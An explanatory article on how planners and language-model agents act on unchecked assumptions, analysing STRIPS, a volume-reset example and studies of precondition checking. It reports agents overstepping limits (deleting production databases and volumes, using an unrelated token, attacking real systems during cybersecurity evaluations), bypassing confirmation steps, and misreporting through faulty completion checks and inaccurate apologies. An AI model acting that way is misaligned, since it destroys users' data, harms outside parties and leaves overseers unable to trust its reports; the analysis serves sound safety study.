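# Unchecked preconditions and default assumptions in AI planning

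## What a plan takes for granted

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal from the present situation. It took shape in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot cart that pushed boxes from room to room. Software agents that run on large language models now face the same problem when they operate servers, databases and file systems. Both kinds of planner work from an incomplete description of the world and fill the gaps with default assumptions, so a plan can go badly wrong even when every step of the reasoning behind it was correct.

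### States, actions and validity

Much of the vocabulary comes from STRIPS, the program that planned for the robot Shakey. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) defines a planning problem by an initial world model, a set of operators and a goal. The world model, or state, is a set of logical sentences that describe a situation. An operator, or action, has a precondition and effects. The precondition must hold when the action starts for the action to work as described. The effects are the facts the action makes true or false. The paper writes them as a delete list of facts that may no longer be true afterwards and an add list of facts that become true. For example, the action push(k, m, n) moves object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list contains those two facts, and the add list contains the facts that the robot and the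 object are at n.

A goal is a formula that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions. Testing a plan is bookkeeping. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote the test down in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. By their definition a sequence a₁ … aₙ is a valid plan for initial state M₀ and goal G if there are states M₁ … Mₙ such that:

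- closed(Mᵢ₋₁) entails the precondition of aᵢ, for every step i;
- Mᵢ = (Mᵢ₋₁ − delete list of aᵢ) ∪ add list of aᵢ;
- closed(Mₙ) entails G.

Here closed(M) is M plus the negation of every fact not in M. This is the closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded or derivable as true counts as false.

Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which only changes the model, from its "action routine", which moves the robot. A plan's validity is tested using only the operators.

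### Resetting a staging environment

Suppose an agent has to reset a test environment. A staging service S, on which engineers try out changes before release, keeps its data on a storage volume v7. A volume is a virtual disk, and a service mounts it in order to read and write there. The goal is that S has a clean volume, and the agent's plan is detach(v7, S), delete(v7), create(v8), attach(v8, S). The planner has these descriptions to work with:

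| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| detach(v, s) | s mounts v | s mounts v | (none) |
| delete(v) | v exists; no service mounts v | v exists; v is clean | (none) |
| create(v) | v does not exist | (none) | v exists; v is clean |
| attach(v, s) | v exists | (none) | s mounts v |

The initial state contains two facts: v7 exists, and S mounts v7. It has no entry for P, the production service that customers use. In fact, P also mounts v7, and the only backups of v7 are stored on v7 itself.

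| Step | What the planner tests | State in the model afterwards | Situation in the world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (nothing) | v7 exists; S mounts v7 | S and P both mount v7, which also holds its own backups |
| detach(v7, S) | S mounts v7: on record, so true | v7 exists | P still mounts v7 |
| delete(v7) | v7 exists: on record, so true. No service mounts v7: no mount on record, so true | (no facts) | If the storage system obeys, P's data and all the backups are gone |
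| create(v8) | v8 does not exist: not on record, so true | v8 exists; v8 is clean | There is a clean v8 |
| attach(v8, S) | v8 exists: on record, so true | v8 exists; v8 is clean; S mounts v8 | S has a clean volume and P has no data |

The last state satisfies the goal, so the planner reports a valid plan, and there is no mistake anywhere in the calculation.

If the storage system carries out the commands, the goal is also true in the real world at the end, and an agent that finished by checking whether S has a clean volume would find that it does. Deleting v7 isn't necessary for the goal as stated, since S could have received v8 while v7 stayed where it was. The agent deletes v7 because resets usually include deleting the old volume. The plan is still valid because the definition of validity requires only that each step be applicable, not that it be needed.

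The 1971 planner would have stopped at delete(v7), because Fikes and Nilsson required a precondition to follow logically from the model, and "no service mounts v7" does not follow from a model that contains nothing about P. The closing step in the later definition treats anything missing from the model as false.

### A conditional claim

Vladimir Lifschitz proved in 1987 that if a STRIPS plan passes the validity test and two conditions hold, the agent can execute the plan from the real situation, and the closed final state will be true of the result. The first condition is that every fact in the closed initial state, negations included, is true of the real situation. The second is that every action description is sound, meaning that whenever the precondition is true, the action is possible, changes the facts on its two lists as described, and leaves every other fact unchanged. The Archive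 of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a machine-checked version of the theorem.

So "this plan is valid" means that the plan will reach its goal if the model and the initial state are correct. In the example, the closed initial state contains "P does not mount v7", which is false, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what the plan will do.

A better validator removes only errors in checking a plan against the model. Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator comes with a proof of correctness, and they found bugs in VAL, an established validator that accepted some wrong plans. The Archive of Formal Proofs file also contains a proof of soundness for every well-formed planning problem without either condition, but the proof constructs the "real" situation from the initial state and the "real" actions from their descriptions, so the model is guaranteed to match that world. Someone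 still has to inspect the storage system to find out whether it resembles that world too.

### The four assumptions

The planner made the closed-world assumption by treating its record of mounts as complete. But the agent may have listed only the mounts that its staging credentials let it see, and P may belong to another account. Whether the planner can treat a missing entry as a "no" depends on how the record was made.

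It also assumed that nobody would mount v7 between the reading of the record and the deletion. This is the persistence assumption, the rule that a fact stays as it was unless an action in the plan changes it. It began as a way to save work. An earlier planner, by Cordell Green, needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves alone, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. With n actions and m kinds of fact, that can mean up to n × m extra statements, and the planner may have to reason through them again after every step. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed to list only what an action changes and to assume that the rest still holds. *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), a note from John McCarthy's files, puts the convention into one axiom:

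db(p, result(a, s)) ≡ if not precondition(a, s) then db(p, s), else (db(p, s) and not deleted(p, a, s)) or add(p, a, s)

Here db(p, s) means that proposition p is in the database for situation s, and result(a, s) is the situation after action a. A proposition is in the new database if the action added it, or if it was in the old one and the action did not delete it. The axiom governs the database, while the note uses a separate predicate, holds(p, s), for what is true in the world. The update rule does not make the two agree when someone else changes the world. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists among the program's limits the assumption that nothing changed except through the planned actions. When Shakey executed the program's plans, the result often differed from the state the planner had predicted.

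The normality default is the presumption that nothing unusual prevents an action from working, unless there is information to the contrary. Here that means presuming there is no administrator's lock on v7, no expired credentials, no outage at the storage provider, and so on. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock plans to feed his cat by opening a can, emptying it into a bowl and setting the bowl before the cat. This works unless the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or has been frightened by the dishwasher. Nobody can list every such exception for a real-world action, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

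Finally, the planner assumed that the model was complete, with every precondition and effect that matters written into it. The description of delete(v) doesn't list the loss of the volume's contents as an effect, or a backup stored somewhere other than v as a precondition. Pollock explains that such omissions are hard to avoid because which effects belong in a description depends on the problem. Striking a match displaces air and slightly warms the atmosphere, but a sensible designer leaves those effects out. The weight a cat gains from a meal is irrelevant until the cat is balancing on a board that is about to give way. A designer who wrote delete(v) with scratch volumes in mind could reasonably have ignored backups.

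Whether an omission falls under normality or completeness is a matter of judgement. Designers leave out expired credentials on purpose, because these rarely matter and produce an error when they do, but somebody should have written in the backups.

In the volume example, persistence and normality happened to hold. The closed-world assumption failed because of P, and the assumption that the model was complete failed because of the backups. The damage was permanent only because both assumptions failed. If the backups had been elsewhere, the engineers could have restored P after an outage, and if P had not mounted the volume, the deletion would have destroyed only staging data that the reset was meant to discard.

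Pollock instead names two traditional assumptions, that the planner has all the relevant knowledge at the start and that nothing important happens except through the agent's actions. He treats the second as a corollary of the first, since an outside event is one more thing the planner doesn't know about. That is logically fair, but someone building an agent needs different solutions for the two problems. A wider search of the mount records would have found P, but it wouldn't help with a service that mounts v7 a minute later.

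### Silent and loud failure

Under the 1985 axiom, an action whose precondition is false changes nothing. Real software doesn't guarantee this, and what happens at delete(v7) depends on how the storage system was written. The system may check the mounts itself, refuse to delete the volume, and return an error indicating that P is using v7. This is a loud failure, in which the action fails with an error that the agent can see and respond to. Here the agent loses only time. Or the system may delete the volume and return a success code. This is a silent failure, in which an action does the wrong thing and raises no error, so the agent goes on to create(v8).

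Calls that only read data can fail silently too. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial search interface that expects company-size ranges to be written with a comma, as in "51,200". A query in that format returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen, "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter. A query that used "vice_president" instead of the vendor's term, "vp", returned no results. Every response carried HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and no error field. Similarly, an agent that misspelled a parameter when asking a storage system which services mount v7 could get an empty list and take it as evidence that deletion is safe.

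Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice faults by injecting a single fault into most runs of 24 multi-step tasks from a standard benchmark of tool use. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element, like the record of mounts in the volume example. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of the runs with a plausible wrong value. The lower figure overstates how well they detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which nothing was wrong. The six models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were small or already dated by late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones, but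 the gap between the two kinds of fault is large enough to take seriously.

The difference matters because people and programs downstream can recover from an honest report that the data is unavailable, but not from confidently invented data (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026). It matters even more for a deletion, because there may be nothing left to restore by the time anyone notices.

According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), most agent systems assume that a tool call either succeeds or fails outright. If create(v8) times out, the agent sees an error, but the volume may still exist, and a simple retry could create a second one.

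### Why a planner cannot check everything

A planner has to assume some things, because an agent that had to establish every condition would never get as far as detach(v7, S). To establish just that no service mounts v7, the agent calls the storage system for a list of mounts. That call has its own preconditions: the credentials must cover every account, the server must interpret the filter correctly, and the list must be current. Checking each of these takes further calls, which have their own preconditions, and the agent's earlier answers go out of date while it works through them.

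Pollock concludes that people never know everything that might be relevant to any plan, so they can't guarantee its success and instead look for plans that are likely to work. He adds that plans fail much more often because the planner's beliefs are incomplete than because they are false. The volume plan is an example, since both entries in its initial state were true.

Some defaults are unavoidable, but that doesn't justify the one that led to the loss of P's data. A single request for the mounts of v7 across all accounts would have revealed P, with very little effort compared with what was at stake.

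### Agents that plan in text

In a STRIPS planner, a reviewer can read the precondition of delete(v), see that it doesn't require a backup, and add that requirement. A language-model agent usually has no such list of preconditions. In this kind of agent, a large language model receives a request and descriptions of some tools, then writes a call to one of them. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the output as text, and the model chooses again. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes this loop as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the agent sees messages and tool outputs but never the full state behind them. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a tool into a name, a natural-language description, a parameter schema, and an implementation, and the model sees all of these except the implementation. If the rule that nobody may have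 the volume mounted exists only in a delete tool's code, the model cannot read it.

Tool descriptions are also often poor. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to software. They found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 servers and no description of the return value in 3,093. The protocol has optional labels for tools. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one label marks a tool as destructive, so that the surrounding software can ask a person to confirm the call. That would be useful for delete(v7), but the label doesn't indicate that the person should check whether another service has the volume mounted.

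Preconditions exist whether or not anyone has written them down. *StateMirror* (2026), a system that inspects coding agents' commands before they run, extracts the unstated conditions that a command relies on, such as the existence of a file or a Python package, and tests them with read-only checks. Without such a system, an agent relies on the model's guess about what the tool needs instead of a list of preconditions.

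## How language-model agents come to act on guesses

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, much as P loses its data in the volume example. Its founder published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). According to Crane, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token, which works as a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send a single volumeDelete request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held production data, and the backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

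The deletion would have been harmless if no production service had relied on the volume and a copy of the data had existed somewhere the deletion couldn't reach. Neither condition holds for v7. The command that Crane published contains a volume identifier but doesn't mention an environment. He doesn't explain where the agent got the identifier, so staging and production may have shared the volume, or the agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one. In either case, checking which services and environments used the volume would have exposed the problem. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

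At first, Crane's most recent backup was three months old, and he spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab (2026), writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company later recovered the database with all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported the recovery within the week.

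### A lost record and a check of the wrong folder

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data engineering courses, lost his course platform two months earlier and gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, keeps a state file that lists what it has built. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one. When his agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform on the new computer, Terraform found no state file and began to build the whole platform from scratch, on the closed-world assumption that anything not on record does not exist. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

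He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it did this with Amazon's command-line tools, he copied over an archive from the old computer that contained the original state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. When it couldn't finish the deletion piece by piece, it switched to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that this would be cleaner. That command deletes everything listed in the state file, so the file had to list only duplicates, but the old file listed the production platform.

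The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and every snapshot Grigorev could see, including two and a half years of student work. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev says that the setup mistake on the new laptop produced only duplicates and that he caught it, although Fortune (2026) traces the loss to that mistake. The loss required a second error, in which one of the agent's actions changed a fact that its next action depended on. A STRIPS planner would have tracked that change if somebody had listed it among the effects of unpacking. A preview of what `terraform destroy` was about to remove would have included the production database, but nobody was looking at previews by then. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, the agent was running in a mode that skips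 permission requests.

An agent can also check its work and still miss the failure. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and sent a move command for each file. According to Gupta's analysis, as reported in an article in the AI Incident Database, Windows renames a moved file when the destination folder doesn't exist. Each file therefore got the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

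In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how the agent then listed the source folder, found it empty and declared the step complete. The folder would also have been empty after a successful move, so the check could not distinguish success from failure. Listing the destination folder before the first move would have shown that it did not exist.

### A live database in the place of a disposable one

The evidence for the next case is thinner because it comes from one pseudonymous developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from Prisma, a toolkit that manages such changes. The command accepts the address of a "shadow database", a scratch database that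 Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

The lost data included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report on the post. Two tables disappeared entirely because Prisma rebuilt the database structure from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

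According to Antipov's headline, the model confused production with a test environment. The command fits another explanation equally well: the model may have identified the database correctly but misunderstood the parameter, whose name doesn't make it obvious that Prisma will wipe whatever it points to. Comparing the database's address with the one the live site used would have caught the first mistake. It wouldn't have caught the second, because the model would already have expected the addresses to match, and only the documentation would have helped. A reviewer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to guard against both mistakes.

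### Models that took the internet for a simulation

The agents above filled gaps in what they had been told, whereas Anthropic's models were told something false in a set of cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations.

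The attacks were harmless only if every machine within reach was part of the exercise. The prompt was evidence that they all were, and a realistic-looking target was weak evidence against it, because designers make these exercises realistic on purpose. The models differed in how they responded to stronger evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company, and found a real company with the same name. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning. It continued the attack each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

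Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its connections and because the system date was in 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. The current date is later than a model's training data even in real use, so it could not show whether the environment was staged. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the evaluation.

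An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Before the first run, the operators should have made the obvious check of trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. A model could have tried this too, but a response from outside would have helped only if the model then dropped the premise in its prompt, and Mythos 5 explained away plenty of evidence against that premise.

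### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against guessing, admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed what it had failed to check. Crane calls the reply a confession and presents it as evidence of how the agent failed. Live Science took the headline of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the reply.

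The model generated the reply after a customer asked it to explain the deletion. It could draw on the conversation, which included its rules, the command and the result, but it had no stored record of why it had issued the command. Parts of the reply may still be accurate. Anyone with the session's log can check whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The log can't confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging, because that is a claim about what produced the command. One of the rules in the reply is also narrower than the admission suggests. It forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through a web request.

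Gemini's apology was wrong about what had happened. A reader quoted it in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. According to the apology, the move commands had sent the files to "an unknown location", but Gupta's analysis, which Slashdot reports beside the apology, is that the files had overwritten one another. Anyone who trusted the apology would have searched for files that no longer existed.

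Records from the time of the action are better evidence. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user who lost the contents of a whole drive argued from the log of tool calls. The log showed that the user had approved an earlier deletion of a single file, but it contained no user decision on three later shell commands, including the one that deleted the drive's contents. The report is unverified, but anyone with the log could check it. Anthropic relies on reasoning that its models wrote during the runs, which hindsight can't have shaped. But that reasoning is also generated text and may leave out what actually led to an action.

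Some widely read stories include neither kind of record. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The article relied on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Such stories also can't be used to work out how often agents act on guesses. Only Anthropic gives a total number of runs, and it was looking for break-ins on the open internet, which is a much narrower question.

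### Who should have prevented the loss

Crane blames Cursor for marketing safeguards that failed, but he blames Railway even more. He objects that Railway's API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, that a token he had created to manage web domains could also delete volumes, and that Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself.

Abdelwahab replies that the API carried out an authenticated request, as it always had, and that automated deployment scripts depend on this. But he concedes that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

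Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token has full permissions. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating one. A token for staging alone would probably have protected the production volume, unless the two environments shared it. But apart from a login scheme for outside apps, the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab's reply doesn't show that one was available.

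Abdelwahab and Crane each have a point about the backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the old API call only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But Crane could neither see nor restore them, so anyone planning a deletion at PocketOS should have treated them as absent. How much Railway can recover may also depend on how the data was lost. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that deleting a volume is an infrastructure-level event, and so a very different case.

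Neither party is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was writing on the company's blog. But on the facts they agree on, an undo period, a narrower token or a truly separate backup would each have limited the damage from a bad guess without preventing the guess. A confirmation step might have interrupted it, provided that the agent couldn't confirm on its own behalf. Prisma, writing about its own toolkit, warns that agents often bypass such steps, and that when a warning blocks an unattended run, the error message includes the option that skips the warning. Prisma also describes a case in which a request concerning one field ended with 87 dropped tables, because a settings file pointed at production and nothing in the tool checked for this.

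### Why agents guess

The PocketOS agent had an instruction never to guess. Following it requires distinguishing guesses from other beliefs, but the usual agent design has no separate record of which beliefs are guesses. The model has only the transcript of its session. If nobody has looked up which services use a volume, the transcript contains nothing on the subject, not even an entry marked "unknown", and the model fills in whatever seems likely. The resulting command looks the same as one written after checking the volume.

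Instructions usually leave facts out as well, and the omissions matter most when something goes wrong. At PocketOS, the agent hit a credential error and responded by deleting a volume. Grigorev's agent couldn't finish removing the duplicates one at a time, so it switched to terraform destroy. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. In each case, the person in charge had described a task, the expected method failed, and the agent substituted an action with different preconditions that nobody had discussed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer gives a similar but unverified account of an agent that was asked to analyse a connection error and deleted the database and its disk, leaving an empty one.

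The agent could have asked before making the switch. Asking would have delayed PocketOS only briefly. Agents sometimes raise concerns unprompted, and Grigorev's had advised him to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. About an hour into the deployment, the agent announced that it was replacing a targeted deletion with a general one and went ahead. Grigorev read the explanation, found it logical and let it continue. So even a question might not have saved the platform unless it had mentioned that the state file now listed production infrastructure.

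Better instructions can remove some of the guesswork. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clearer instructions help, but only for gaps the prompt's author can foresee. Crane would have had to foresee that a credential problem in staging could lead to a volume deletion.

### Giving an agent an explicit belief

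Another remedy is to keep a record of the unknown facts outside the model. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they can consult such a record. A world model here is a component that predicts what an action will lead to. They argue that prediction alone can hide uncertainty about the present. For example, a driver who wants to change lanes may imagine several futures in which the blind spot is empty, and then hit a car that was already there.

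The same thing can happen with the volume v7. Suppose there is a 5% chance that P has it mounted. If a simulator samples ten possible outcomes of delete(v7), there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten will be harmless. An agent that asked directly what might be using the volume would learn of the risk immediately.

Kumar and colleagues therefore add a belief state that the agent can query in plain language. Formally the belief at time t is

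bₜ = P(sₜ | hₜ)

where sₜ is the actual situation and hₜ is the history of observations and actions. The updates are simple. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cupboards, each starts with a probability of 1/5. After the agent has searched two without finding it, those two drop to zero and the other three rise to 1/3. If it finds the mug, that cupboard gets probability 1.

The experiment used three text-based games: household chores in ALFWorld, school science in ScienceWorld, and navigation with a limited field of view in BabyAI. Kumar and colleagues ran three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6), each with two standard ways of prompting an agent. They compared the plain agent with versions that added belief queries, a checker to reject invalid actions, or both. The version with both earned more reward than the plain agent, and earned it faster, in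 every combination.

Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve in the first two games, where access to beliefs made it only slightly more efficient. In BabyAI, access to beliefs helped it substantially, but the invalid-action checker helped little, probably because the model seldom tried anything invalid. This suggests that a capable model can still need help with what it hasn't seen, even when the actions it attempts are valid, as the deletion request at PocketOS was.

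To test whether the gain came only from better notes on what the agent had already seen, Kumar and colleagues gave the two smaller models a version that kept the notes and dropped the belief. When asked about an object the agent hadn't seen, this version reported only that the agent had not yet observed it. This helped in some settings, but the full belief, which also listed the places where the object could still be, did consistently better. In a further test, where some places were much likelier than others, the agents found objects sooner when the list included probabilities, although by the end they did about equally well with or without them.

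The researchers built these accurate beliefs by hand from knowledge of how each game works, and some of the benefit came from that knowledge. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that the game had placed in a rubbish bin. With only the action checker, it ran out of moves searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it received a list that left those places out, and it eventually tried the bin. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary company's servers, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how an agent could learn one.

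An agent that looks in the wrong cupboard in these games loses only a move, so the experiment measures how well agents search, not whether they would hold back from an irreversible deletion. An agent also might not consult the belief at all. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Qian and colleagues in which agents with access to a perfect simulator often failed to use it when it would have helped.

For v7, a note saying that mounts in other accounts are unknown would match the weaker version in the experiment. The stronger version would name P as one of the services that might be using the volume. To write it, someone would have to recognise that other services' mounts matter to a deletion and then find out which services there are.

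## Working out what an action requires

The command itself often shows some of what an action requires. The command `python reproduce.py` can work only if the current folder contains a file of that name and the machine has Python, and software can check both without knowing the agent's goal. Other requirements, such as a backup of v7 stored somewhere else, don't appear in the command. To handle these, a designer can mark where the list of preconditions is incomplete and let the planner allow for the gaps, or a program can study what was true when the action worked before.

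### Reading conditions off the command

*StateMirror* extracts conditions from the commands of coding agents. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that action a takes for granted, and let ψ(p, s) be the result of testing condition p in state s. The state covers the files, the working folder, the installed packages and so on, just before the action runs. The violated assumptions are then

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

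and any call for which this set isn't empty counts as "hallucinated tool use". Suppose an agent runs a script that contains the line `from dvc import DVC`, which loads something called DVC from a package called dvc. The detector handles the call in four steps:

1. It normalises the call, which means writing it in a standard form with the type of action, the working folder, the parameters and any Python code. Since this command runs a script, it also reads the script's source.
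2. It parses the code and extracts two conditions, importable(dvc) and symbol_defined(dvc, DVC).
3. It probes the workspace without changing or running anything. The package exists, but its main file neither defines DVC nor passes it on from elsewhere.
4. It reports that H contains symbol_defined(dvc, DVC), so the agent learns which name is missing before the script runs.

The conditions depend on the operation. Reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one generally requires only the folder around it.

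If the detector can't work out a value from the text of the command, it leaves the condition out, and if a probe is inconclusive, it treats the condition as met. That suits coding agents, because a missed violation usually ends in an error message. It would be the wrong default for delete(v7), because a probe that couldn't detect mounts in other accounts would be inconclusive, and the deletion would go ahead.

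### How often the conditions are false

Before testing the detector, the researchers studied 4,398 runs in which SWE-agent, a coding agent, tried to fix bugs in Python projects. Of the agent's 120,801 calls, 9,595 (about 8%) rested on a false assumption. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. This difference doesn't show that false assumptions caused the failures, because the failed runs were also nearly twice as long, averaging about 30 calls against 16, and so had more chances for a mistake. The rates per call were much closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

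About 43% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders, and 42% concerned Python packages and the names inside them. When a false assumption made a command fail and the agent later got it right, recovery took a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. After 30.3% of these failures, the agent never retried the command and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

The researchers found their candidates by looking for errors, either from commands that failed or from editor commands that the agent's software rejected. The study therefore largely missed calls that assumed something false but raised no error. It wouldn't have counted the deletion at PocketOS, because that request succeeded. The 8% is roughly the rate of failures that raised an error, and it can't be used to work out the rate of failures that raised none.

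The test of the detector used 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Annotators judged that 1,401 of the calls violated a precondition. The detector caught 72.2% of these violations, and 94.0% of the calls it flagged were violations. It took a median of 1.50 milliseconds per call. Three language models also judged the same calls from a condensed account of the workspace. The best of them, Qwen3.7 Plus, caught 53.5% of the violations, and 69.4% of its flags were right. It took a median of nearly 18 seconds per call. A version of the detector that flagged every extracted condition without testing it caught 97.9% of the violations, but only 57.9% of its flags were right. Most of the detector's advantage therefore comes from testing the conditions against the workspace.

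The detector missed 390 violations. In 201 of them, it had failed to extract the condition from the code or command, for instance because the condition lay in a command-line option or an argument to a library function. In another 87, it had failed to reconstruct a relevant file. Only 13 misses came from the probing itself, so the detector rarely failed to check a condition correctly once it had identified it.

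In a live trial, the researchers replayed 79 runs in which the detector had found a violation. They blocked the faulty call in each run and let the agent continue from there with the warning. The agents took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens than in the unblocked runs, but they solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way, because an error message would have given them much the same information slightly later.

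A warning before delete(v7) would be far more useful, since that failure can be silent and permanent. But the command specifies only the volume, so the condition that no service mounts it would be on the list only if somebody had written a rule requiring that condition for deletions. *StateMirror* allows new rules of this kind to be added but can't generate them.

### Saying where the list is complete

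Designers usually know which of their action descriptions they wrote carefully and which they dashed off. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, gave them a way to put this on record. They distinguish the descriptions available to the planner, D, from the complete and correct ones, D_true. Everything in D is right, but D may leave things out. The designer then adds statements such as:

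- DoesNotRelyOn(a, x): action a has neither x nor its negation as a precondition.
- DoesNotMakeFalse(a, x): action a does not make x false.

If the first statement holds for every fact x missing from action a's listed preconditions, the list is complete. The designer is again making the closed-world assumption, but deliberately and for one action at a time. The assumption covers only facts the model can express, so the qualification problem remains.

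A program can then search a plan for risks, places where an omission could make the plan fail. It works backwards from the goal, keeping a list of the facts that the rest of the plan needs. At each action, it crosses off the facts that the action supplies. For each remaining fact, it records a risk that the action might make that fact false, unless the designer has ruled that out. It records another risk if the action's list of preconditions may be incomplete, then adds the known preconditions to the list of needed facts. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan times the number of facts. Garland and Lesh prove that if a plan is valid in D and has no risks, it is also valid in D_true. The proof assumes that the designer's statements are correct and that the planner knows the initial state completely.

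Suppose the goal of the reset also includes the fact that every production service keeps its data. None of the four actions supplies this fact, so the program records four risks, one for each action that might destroy it. The designer can dismiss three of them, because detaching v7 from S, creating v8 and attaching v8 don't touch production data. The risk at delete(v7) remains even if nobody has thought of shared mounts, because the designer only has to admit that deleting a volume might destroy production data.

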